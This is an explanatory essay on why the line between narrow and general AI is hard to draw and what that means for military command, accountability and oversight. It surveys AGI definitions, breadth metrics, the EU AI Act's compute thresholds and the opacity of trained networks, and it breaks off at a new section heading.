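# The Unclear Boundary Between Narrow and General AI, and What It Means for Military Responsibility, Control and Command

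## Narrow AI, general AI and the military chain of command

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as recognising objects in a picture, understanding speech or making a decision. Researchers and officials have long divided it into narrow AI, which does one task or a small fixed set of tasks, and general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The two were easy to tell apart while every working system was plainly narrow, but this became hard in the 2020s, when companies began to train single models that write, translate, program and read images, and then to let those models act over many steps with little supervision.

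The boundary between narrow and general AI matters especially to armed forces because the law of war and military organisation both assume that someone understands the equipment in use, controls it and answers for the result. That assumption holds less well for a system with no fixed set of tasks than for a rifle or a radar, whose purpose is known. It holds even less well if nobody can understand how the system works or if the system acts without step-by-step instructions.

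### The terms

The usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could only play chess. A military example is Project Maven in 2017, its first year, when the Pentagon wanted software to pick out objects in drone video. The immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, according to an early article on the website of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

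General AI has no agreed example. It would be a single system that could do any desk job in an insurance company, from claims to hiring, or fill any post on an army's headquarters staff. Definitions differ on how many tasks a system must do and how well, and Fortune (2026) describes several recent attempts to measure whether a system qualifies.

A general-purpose model is a trained model that people can use for many different tasks, whether or not it counts as general AI. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, explain a tax form and correct a spreadsheet. The US military gives its staff such models through the GenAI.mil platform, which offered Google's Gemini before adding ChatGPT and Grok in September 2026, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center (2026).

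An AI system is opaque when people cannot tell from its workings why it gave an output or what else it can do. For example, a chatbot may cite a court case that never existed, and its makers cannot identify the part of the model that produced the error. An image-recognition program may label a lorry as a rocket launcher, and the intelligence analyst who sees the label cannot tell whether the program relied on the vehicle's shape or on a shadow beside it. There are several kinds of opacity, and some are easier to fix than others.

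Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a person's involvement. A driverless car has a lot of autonomy, while the Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, has some because it can land itself if it loses contact with its operators. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) defines autonomy more narrowly. It distinguishes automated systems, which follow if-then rules and always give the same output for the same input, from autonomous ones, which make guesses from probabilities. By that definition, the drone's emergency landing is closer to automation. The broader definition is more useful for questions of responsibility, because the person is equally absent whether the machine followed a rule or made a guess. Legal definitions of autonomous weapons depend more specifically on whether the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human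 intervention.

An agent is a model connected to tools, memory and a control loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. In the loop, software passes the goal to the model, the model proposes a step, the software carries it out with a tool (a search, a database query, a file edit), and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives running an email campaign as an everyday example. Its military example is Agent Network, a Pentagon project whose agents continuously scan intelligence feeds and present commanders with options.

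Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent, and the leading companies differ in what they emphasise. OpenAI stresses that the system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that calls one tool and a program that works for days towards an objective can both be called agents, so a statement about "military agents" may cover systems with very different degrees of autonomy.

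### Minds and range

The older terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" cause a lot of confusion here. The philosopher John Searle distinguished them in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle rejected strong AI because he held that brains cause minds and that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.

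Searle asked whether a program could have a mind, which is a separate question from whether AI is narrow or general, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do. If he was right, a program could be general enough to do every job in an army headquarters without having a mind or understanding any of those jobs. Some reference works nonetheless conflate the two. EBSCO treats "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and lists chatbots under it alongside chess programs, while an archived version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* warns against confusing the two distinctions.

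Someone who confuses general AI with conscious AI will watch for signs of consciousness, and may pay little attention when a system without those signs takes on more and more kinds of tasks.

The earliest known definition of AGI explicitly included military work. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, gave it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might destabilise relations between great powers. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that they need not be conscious or have any ability irrelevant to their use. The test was whether they could replace people in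 tasks ranging from organising a mine or a factory to flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

This is a test of whether a system can replace a person, and a system can pass it for some posts and fail it for others, a point that later discussion often lost. Gubrud expected AI to develop "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which fairly describes models that outdo specialists at some tasks and fail at easy ones. Gubrud also wrote that people tire, go home, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, while a fully automated war machine would start on command, without delay or resistance.

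Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term "artificial general intelligence." Other researchers arrived at it in the 2000s, and Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution* recounts their surprise, around 2005, at learning that he had used it first.

### A reassurance from 2017

On April 3, 2017, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, spoke at Georgetown University about what the military wanted from AI. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, paraphrased him as saying that the military was not interested in general AI. Selva described general AI as a "self-aware machine that thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong" and compared it to the robot assassin in the film *Terminator 2*. Narrow AI meant teaching a machine a specific task, and Selva proposed using it to help people decide faster in a complicated battle.

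The contrast combines several ideas, since "a specific task" is about range, "self-aware" is about minds, and a machine with its own view of right and wrong suggests one that might disobey. Selva also saw that narrowness alone does little to guarantee safety. He said he worried that some country would build narrow AI into a weapon that kills without human intervention, and gave the example of an algorithm that targets every grey-haired man with a flat-top haircut, a description of himself. Such a weapon would be extremely narrow and would follow a rule anyone could read, so its danger would come entirely from its autonomy.

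Selva was in effect giving two assurances, that the military would use narrow systems and that people would keep the decision to kill. He repeated the second to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2017, saying that it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He warned that doing so risked unleashing "a set of robots that we do not know how to control". He placed that prospect "way off in the future" but asked for immediate attention to it.

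The first assurance, a promise to stay on one side of the boundary between narrow and general AI, binds nobody unless a purchasing officer, a military lawyer and a member of Congress can each tell which side a given system is on. In 2017 they could. Project Maven, for example, had one job and a countable list of objects to find. Its founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), is dated April 26, three weeks after Selva's talk. Experts also had good reason to think that software would stay within its list. In 2018 Chatham House could still write that data-driven algorithms "cannot generalize" and consider only the variables that their designers identified early on.

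Nine years later, in May 2026, the department's chief digital and AI officer described to Congress how this work had grown. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, traced its development from Maven's drone video to the Maven Smart System, a shared display for planning and targeting with more than 50,000 users, from deployed troops up to the president. GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users, and the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through it, for uses ranging from searching the US Code to giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see the same shift, from separate projects such as image recognition to frontier models, the most capable of their day, connected to operational data on classified networks.

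None of this means that the Pentagon has acquired general AI, but nobody can now check a claim that it uses only narrow AI. Nobody can list all the tasks of a general-purpose model with a million users, and there was no identifiable moment when Maven crossed from one category into the other. Congress no longer treats general AI as something the military can simply decline. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior Pentagon officials will make policy for advanced AI and AGI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

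### Model, agent and deployed system

Part of the confusion comes from asking whether "the system" is narrow without saying what "the system" includes. Richard, Frase and colleagues distinguish three nested levels in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, tools and control loop. The deployed system consists of agents, human operators and the organisation around them.

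A judgement about a model may not hold for an agent built on it, because each output becomes the next input. Suppose a model gets a single step right 99 times in 100. If the steps were independent, the agent would complete 50 of them without an error only about 60 per cent of the time. In practice, an early mistake affects later steps, so testers' results for single outputs are an even poorer guide to the whole run. An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions can also behave differently in June from the version testers examined in March, even though nobody has installed an update.

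Agents that work well alone can also fail together. In one of the paper's scenarios, a planning system has separate agents model supplies, strike options and intelligence collection, and a coordinating agent merges their results into courses of action for a commander. Each of the three specialist agents is fairly narrow, but the whole system does much of a planning staff's work. Even if each agent's output is sound, the strike plan may require fuel that the supply plan has allocated elsewhere. The people who use the system are also part of it. If they come to accept its plans without much checking, its performance changes even though its software stays the same.

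A tool's narrow use can also be falsely reassuring. If an army permitted a very broad model only to sort repair requests into ten categories, the tool would be narrow in use, but the model would still have its other abilities. Richard and colleagues caution that the software around a model may constrain its weaknesses without eliminating them. They argue from how agents work and from a review of published test practice, and they ran no tests of their own. The size of these effects in fielded military systems is still mostly unknown.

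### The chain of command

Command and control is the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Command means setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control means adjusting them as the situation develops.

Authority passes down the chain of command. For example, a brigade commander orders a battalion to hold a river crossing until noon, the battalion commander assigns one company to the bridge, and the company commander decides where to put each platoon. Each officer is accountable to the one above for what the unit did, and delegating a task does not remove that accountability. Commanders who delegate remain answerable for whether they chose a suitable subordinate, gave a clear order and supervised its execution.

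A chain of command can work, and be fair, only if each commander knows roughly what the next one down can do. A battalion commander can guess fairly well what a captain will manage, where the captain will struggle and when to check, because the captain has passed known courses, has led the company on exercises and has the usual human limits.

Armies have commanded people for thousands of years, and people are also general, opaque and autonomous, so none of these properties alone is incompatible with command. But armies know from long experience how people fail, and they have ways to question, retrain and punish them. Little of this carries over to software. For example, an officer who writes an excellent campaign plan can be trusted to read a map, but a model that writes one may not be able to.

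Agents also alter the chain of command when they take over decision rights, which can happen without anyone in the organisation having decided on it. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses its own sources takes over some of these rights, because its choice determines what information reaches the commander. In the Department of War's June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if that is entirely accurate, the agents would still have shaped the list from which the commander chose. It is harder still to know what the next link in the chain can do when there are many agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking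 every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Breadth, opacity and autonomy are separate properties, though new systems tend to combine them and public argument often treats them as one thing called general AI. A contact sea mine has one function and a mechanism that any engineer can follow, yet it explodes with no person involved. An image classifier can be narrow and opaque while an analyst makes every decision. A chatbot that answers a staff officer's questions is broad and opaque, but acts only when someone types a prompt. Each property creates different difficulties for the people who must understand, control and answer for a system. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others, so it matters which property causes which difficulty. For example, limiting a system to fewer tasks will not make its workings easier to understand,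 and a system that people can understand may still act before anyone has time to examine it.

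## How the breadth of an AI system is measured

Breadth looks easier to measure than opacity or autonomy. Testers could list some tasks, try the system on each and report the share it passes. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, turns this into a formula. The tester sorts tasks into N families, sets a pass mark for each, and computes

G = (number of families in which the system's average score reaches the pass mark) / N

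Suppose an army sorts headquarters work into ten families and a model passes seven, so G is 0.7. Someone then splits logistics, which the model failed, into fuel, ammunition, spare parts, medical supply and transport. If the model fails all five, it has passed 7 of 14 families and G drops to 0.5, although the model has not changed.

Any measure of breadth depends on which tasks count, how testers group them and how well a system must perform them. Researchers and legislators have made these choices very differently.

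### Grids and degrees

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it can do. It grades performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. An emerging system, the level below competent, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

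"Levels of AGI" sorts AI systems into two categories of generality and rates their performance within each. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rates the chess computer Deep Blue as exceptional narrow AI and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman narrow AI. It rates the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". Autonomy is rated on a separate scale.

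A system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level in the general column. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share is enough. They mentioned 90 per cent as an example but declined to adopt it. They expected the right figure to be very high but probably below 100, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also noted that showing a system is not general is easier than showing that it is, because testers need only find ordinary tasks that it fails, whereas nobody can list everything a general system should pass.

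The grid lists leading language models in both columns, as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple coding and as emerging AGI overall. This is consistent with the definitions, but it means that anyone placing a model in a column must first specify which tasks they are considering.

The grid's ratings are now mostly of historical interest. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update rated current systems "emerging" rather than "competent". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What counts as AGI having arrived?"), collected results for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that nearly every skilled adult would fail, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office procedures. Whether such a model is competent at "most"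 tasks depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the missing task list.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival families of AGI definitions, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly. But it objects that benchmark selection, certification and future revisions all remain tied to DeepMind, whose own models the grid would rate.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the two columns themselves. They hold that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that nobody can forecast a system's impact without knowing how narrow or general it is. Above a zero for systems that can do nothing, they propose five degrees:

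- G.1: one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is here.
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks. Waymo's driverless car is here.
- G.3: several domains that call for different cognitive abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both here.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection is right, since the 2023 grid classes both a Go program and a driverless car as narrow, although the car has a much wider job. But their own scale is coarse for the kinds of systems armies are now buying. A model that handles three domains and one that handles nearly half of all domains both count as G.3. The scale also depends on "mastery" of a domain without saying how well a system must perform to achieve it, and it does not precisely define the borders between its five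 degrees.

### Comparison with an educated adult

A different approach is to break human intelligence into parts and test for each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by looking for groups of mental tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. A system can score up to 10 points on each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI.

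| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so their latest result is for a model that several others have since overtaken.

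The component scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what it learns. Developers partly compensate by giving models a very long working memory and feeding the history back in each time, which AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* calls a "capability contortion". In a headquarters, such a model would have to reread the whole night's log before it could brief the morning shift.

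The weak point is the averaging. A model with full marks everywhere else and no long-term memory storage at all would score 90. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, and proposes to calculate the score under a range of assumptions about how far they should. The usual tool for this is the generalised mean. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 1, it is

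M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which is 57 per cent for GPT-5. Lowering p makes weak scores count for more. At p = ½ GPT-5 gets 49 per cent, and as p approaches zero its total falls to zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* recommends reporting the whole curve of totals against p and the area under it.

The better version depends on the work. An average is reasonable if each task draws on one or two abilities, because a commander can then give the model the tasks it is good at. In a post that needs all ten abilities every day, the model's weakest ability limits its performance.

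Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and specialised economic know-how from the total score, and they do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation. A model with 57 points therefore cannot be assumed to fill 57 per cent of staff posts. Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach, with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that the new effort is needed because existing ones miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

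### Learning something new

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks. His definition allows for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. He argued against measuring intelligence by a list of skills, because a developer with enough practice data can train a system to do almost any task well. By Chollet's definition, someone who plays a new card game well after three hands is more intelligent than a program that needed ten million hands.

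The ARC-AGI tests grew out of this idea. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so it must work out both the goal and how to reach it. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that leading models scored under 1 per cent and people scored 100 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

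That gap lasted about six months. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter from OpenAI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). ARC Prize also found that the model used fewer actions than the median person in its comparison.

The lower score comes from standard software that is the same for every company's model. The higher score comes from OpenAI's adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses its earlier exploration so that the model can build on it. 吴 concludes that the lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one to that of a complete, specially optimised system. A headquarters would use a model together with its surrounding software, so the higher score is more relevant if the product it buys includes the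 same adapter.

Chollet's measure discounts skill that came from experience, but outsiders rarely know what a large model was trained on, so they cannot apply the discount properly. Quick learning in a small, self-contained environment also does not guarantee success in long procedures with unclear goals, as GPT-6 Astra's AutomationBench score suggests. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI.

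### The European Union's legal test

Lawyers need a test they can apply to a product. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. "Significant" and "wide" are open to interpretation, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

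Engineers estimate training compute as roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (word fragments). Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10²² operations, just under the 10²³ threshold. A model above a second threshold, 10²⁵, is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

Training compute is only loosely related to a model's breadth. The Commission acknowledges this in its guidelines, under which a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training compute exceeded the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can also build broad models with less compute, so some may fall below the threshold. The threshold is useful as a first screen, but hard cases still depend on the range of tasks a model can perform.

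The Act is more useful to armed forces as a source of a definition than as a rule. It does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers only systems, so a company that sells the same model to banks and armies still has duties for the model, such as giving information to firms that build on it. The Act does not cover an agent that a contractor builds on that model solely for an army, but it applies if a police force later adopts the agent.

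### Narrowness as dependence on human tuning

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) makes a fair objection to the textbook definition of narrow AI as intelligence confined to one task or domain. A language model translates, summarises and writes code. Calling it narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain meaningless, but calling it general because it does many things with language gives up the distinction between narrow and general AI. Kriuk instead defines narrowness by who does the adapting.

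The definition is relative to a setting. A system S is "narrow with respect to a deployment context C" if, whenever a change in C requires S to behave differently, the necessary change in S comes from a human "acting on S from outside" and not from S "acting on itself from within". Kriuk concludes that foundation models, the large trained models that people adapt to many uses, are mostly narrow, because people adapt them by writing their prompts, retraining them on new examples and choosing which documents they can consult.

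Kriuk also proposes an index of the opposite quality, adaptivity:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings and the system needs 5 and performs 95 per cent as well, α is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kriuk calls the index crude and concedes that developers can game it by hiding their choices in constants fixed during training. It is also unclear whether a prompt should count as one setting or as many as two hundred.

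The definition gives odd results when applied to familiar systems. Many radars raise their detection threshold when rain or waves increase the background noise. Such a radar is not narrow with respect to weather, even though it only detects objects. A model that can translate Ukrainian, write software and explain the Geneva Conventions is narrow if somebody has to write a new prompt for each task. Kriuk accepts such results and treats capability and narrowness as independent. The claim that foundation models are narrow therefore does not contradict anyone who calls them broad, because the two sides use "narrow" for different properties.

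It is also hard to say what counts as acting from outside. If a colonel tells a captain that a bridge is down and the captain finds another route, the information came from outside but the captain did the adapting. Typing that sentence to a model seems similar. If the sentence counts as human tuning, the captain is narrow too, and if it does not, much ordinary prompting is no longer evidence of narrowness. Kriuk credits a model with adapting to a prompt to the extent that the model, rather than a prompt engineer, does the work. This is sensible, but it requires a judgement about each prompt. A one-line order is probably information, while four pages of rules for reading each radar's data format are tuning.

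Read literally, the definition also requires that a narrow system need technicians for every change that matters, so a system that handled one such change itself and left a thousand to technicians would not count as narrow. Elsewhere, Kriuk writes that narrowness has degrees and that a system needing a hundred interventions is narrower than one needing ten. The graded version is more useful, but it again needs a threshold between narrow and general, which nobody has set.

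The conclusion about foundation models can also change when the model is part of an agent. An agent that looks up its own documents and rewrites its own instructions takes over some of the work that Kriuk assigns to people, even if the model inside it has not changed. Kriuk's book is theoretical and has no experiments, so it does not measure how often this happens.

Still, Kriuk has identified something that commanders need to know, namely whether people or the system itself will change how it responds when an enemy starts using a new decoy. Each change that people make has an author and a date, but there may be no record of either if the system makes the change.

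### One agent under three yardsticks

A hypothetical agent in a brigade headquarters is built on a commercial language model. It reads radar tracks, captions from drone video and messages typed by patrols. It works out which reports concern the same vehicle, keeps a single list of vehicles with their likely positions, and sends the watch officer a summary every ten minutes. It can search databases but cannot give orders.

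The agent is G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because its tasks are closely related and serve one purpose, much like those of a driverless car.

The model inside the agent is general-purpose under the EU's definition because it can do a wide range of tasks, whatever this brigade uses it for. The AI Act does not cover the agent if it is exclusively for military use.

Kriuk's definition can be applied only once something changes. Suppose the brigade receives a new radar that reports altitude in feet, where the old one used metres. The agent is narrow with respect to that change if a contractor has to edit its instructions, but not if the agent notices that every aircraft seems to be flying about three times too high and converts the figures itself.

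These verdicts are all compatible with the same facts. The first depends on the work the agent does, the second on what its model could do, and the third on who adapts it. The 2023 grid could class the agent as narrow or general, because the agent has a clearly scoped job, but Morris and colleagues wanted to rate what a system can do, not how people deploy it.

If the staff then discover that the agent can also draft the next day's patrol plan, write the commander's press statement and check a supply contract, and they start using it for all of these, it moves up to G.3. The army has not bought or installed anything. The agent's EU classification and the answer about the radar stay the same. A contract that permits "narrow AI only" would therefore have to specify which measure applies, and whether it applies to the model or to the agent's current duties.

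### Vague, disputed and unknown boundaries

"Unclear" can mean several things here, and the remedy depends on which is meant.

A boundary is vague if people agree on the concept and on all the facts, and some cases still have no obvious answer. The standard example is a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. In the same way, someone could add skills to the headquarters agent one at a time, and no particular skill would make it general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and that people would probably disagree even about the year, in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

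Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries but that we cannot know where they are. Whether they are right makes little practical difference, because more testing would not find the boundary in either case. Legislators deal with vagueness by picking a point, such as a voting age of 18 or a threshold of 10²³ operations.

The boundary of general AI is disputed when people use "AGI" to mean different things. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither had specified a definition or a test. Definitions differ widely. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one that requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Hendrycks and colleagues require only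 the level of a well-educated adult. Two officers who held these two definitions could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model was AGI. They would need to say which definition they meant, because further tests would not help.

A boundary is unknown if the concept and the pass mark are settled but nobody has taken the measurement. For example, if an army defined "general" as passing seven of its ten types of staff work, and nobody had tested the agent on logistics, the agent might have a definite status that the army didn't yet know. Testing can establish that status, as far as the agent's opacity allows.

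One could object that the blurred boundary proves little, because there are still clear cases on each side. Deep Blue is narrow by every measure in this section. It did one thing, it would fail the EU's test, and IBM's engineers had to adjust it between games. A system that could take any post in a headquarters, learn the job there and remember it the following year would be general by every measure, though nobody has built an agreed example. The terms are therefore still meaningful, and a rule that allowed only narrow software in a missile's fuse would be fairly easy to apply.

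This is a good reply to the claim that vagueness makes the distinction useless, but a weaker reply to the other two problems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat a commercial language model as clearly broad, while Kriuk treats it as clearly narrow if people write its prompts. An untested system may be clearly narrow or clearly general without anyone knowing which. Much of the software that armies now give their staff is of these kinds or is a borderline case. A contract for such software can list the permitted tasks, name the model and state who may change the prompts, without using the words "narrow" and "general".

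## Why a trained network does not show what it can do

An army may not know whether its headquarters agent can plan logistics, because nobody has tested it on that task. An engineer could answer that question about older software by reading its code, but can read every number in a trained model and still not know the answer.

### From written rules to trained weights

Suppose an air-defence programmer writes the rule "if an object flies faster than 250 metres per second, below 100 metres, and sends no identification signal, sound the alarm". When the alarm goes off, anyone who has read the rule knows it was because an object met all three conditions. They also know that the program cannot count lorries, because no line in it deals with lorries.

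A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with no such lines. A photograph enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of its pixels. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as "lorry" or "rocket launcher".

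The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating four steps:

1. Software feeds the network an example with a known answer, such as a photograph of a lorry.
2. It calculates the error L, a measure of how far the network's scores are from the right answer.
3. It works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error.
4. It moves every weight a little in the better direction.

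The last step follows the formula

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 0.4 and η is 0.1, the new weight is 0.46.

Nobody chose the value 0.46, and it means nothing by itself. After many rounds of training, the weights together give good answers. No single weight contains the ability to recognise a lorry, and the same weights help to recognise everything else. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion weights. Carroll (2026), writing for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, writes that a deep learning system, unlike ordinary software, has no line of code that reads "if X then do Y", only statistical correlations learned from data.

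Developers first train a language model on what sounds like one narrow task, predicting the next word in a text. Because the texts include chess games, recipes, court judgments and computer programs, a network that predicts all of them well has to pick up some chess, cookery, law and programming. The developers know how they measured the prediction error, but that doesn't show them which skills reduced it.

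### Where opacity comes from

People may be unable to see how a system works for several reasons, and those arguing about "black boxes" often conflate them. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the user's lack of technical skill, and the way machine learning works at scale. For armies, it helps to divide secrecy further into suppliers' trade secrets and the military's own classified information.

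Technical complexity is the hardest source of opacity to remove. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A small trained model may be transparent, since a patient engineer can follow all of it. A large one is at least opaque in practice. Reading out DeepSeek-V3.1's weights at one per second, for example, would take about 21,000 years. A large model is also opaque in principle if nobody can match what its layers compute to any human concept. Developers also update models frequently, and may replace one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

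A program that is obvious to its programmer may baffle an intelligence analyst who lacks the expertise, but a training course can fix that. Commercial secrecy can remain even when everyone involved is an expert, because a supplier may refuse to disclose what data it used. An army with enough bargaining power can demand disclosure in the contract.

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* by Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, explains how secrecy makes faults in military AI harder to expose than faults in civilian AI. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, the judge notices, and when a hiring program discriminates, applicants sue. Classification keeps outside researchers from the data they would need to find comparable faults in a military system. If someone sues, the US government may also be able to withhold evidence of the fault on national security grounds, under the state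 secrets privilege.

Sullivan adds a problem that making every file public would not solve. After a strike, often nobody can establish who was in the building, so there is no known answer to check the system's output against. People then tend to assume that what they expected to see was there. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and found that confirmation bias was a recurring problem. Those errors were largely human, and the same evidence would be missing with a paper checklist.

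An inspector with a security clearance, a good contract and a doctorate in machine learning could overcome most of these obstacles. But the network's weights still would not show the inspector what it can do, just as they don't show the company's own engineers.

### Why this output, and what else?

"We don't understand the system" can mean that nobody knows why it gave a particular output, or that nobody knows what else it can do. A system can have either problem without the other.

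An image classifier might have 38 possible labels, the number of object classes in Project Maven's first year. Nobody may be able to explain why it labelled a lorry as a rocket launcher, but its last layer outputs only 38 scores, so it clearly cannot draft a letter. A spreadsheet program has the opposite problem. A user can trace any figure back through the formulas to the cells it came from, but nobody could list everything that people can do with a spreadsheet, from payroll to artillery tables.

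Explaining a system's individual decisions does little to show what else the system can do. Carroll recommends "explainable AI", which would show a commander which features led a system to classify a vehicle as hostile, such as its movements, radio emissions and recent locations. An accurate explanation would help the commander judge that vehicle, but it would not reveal whether the underlying model can also write malicious software.

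People can sometimes catch a wrong output without knowing what caused it. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and someone reviews the video, sees no weapon and goes no further. Planning is harder, because an officer who wants to keep the system away from situations where it fails has to know what those situations are, and the officer can infer little about the next mistake from one that was corrected.

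A language model's range of abilities is much harder to establish than a classifier's, because its output is text, a form that sets almost no limit on how the output can be used. Text can be a letter, a battle plan, a computer program or a series of commands to a machine.

### Language models that control robots

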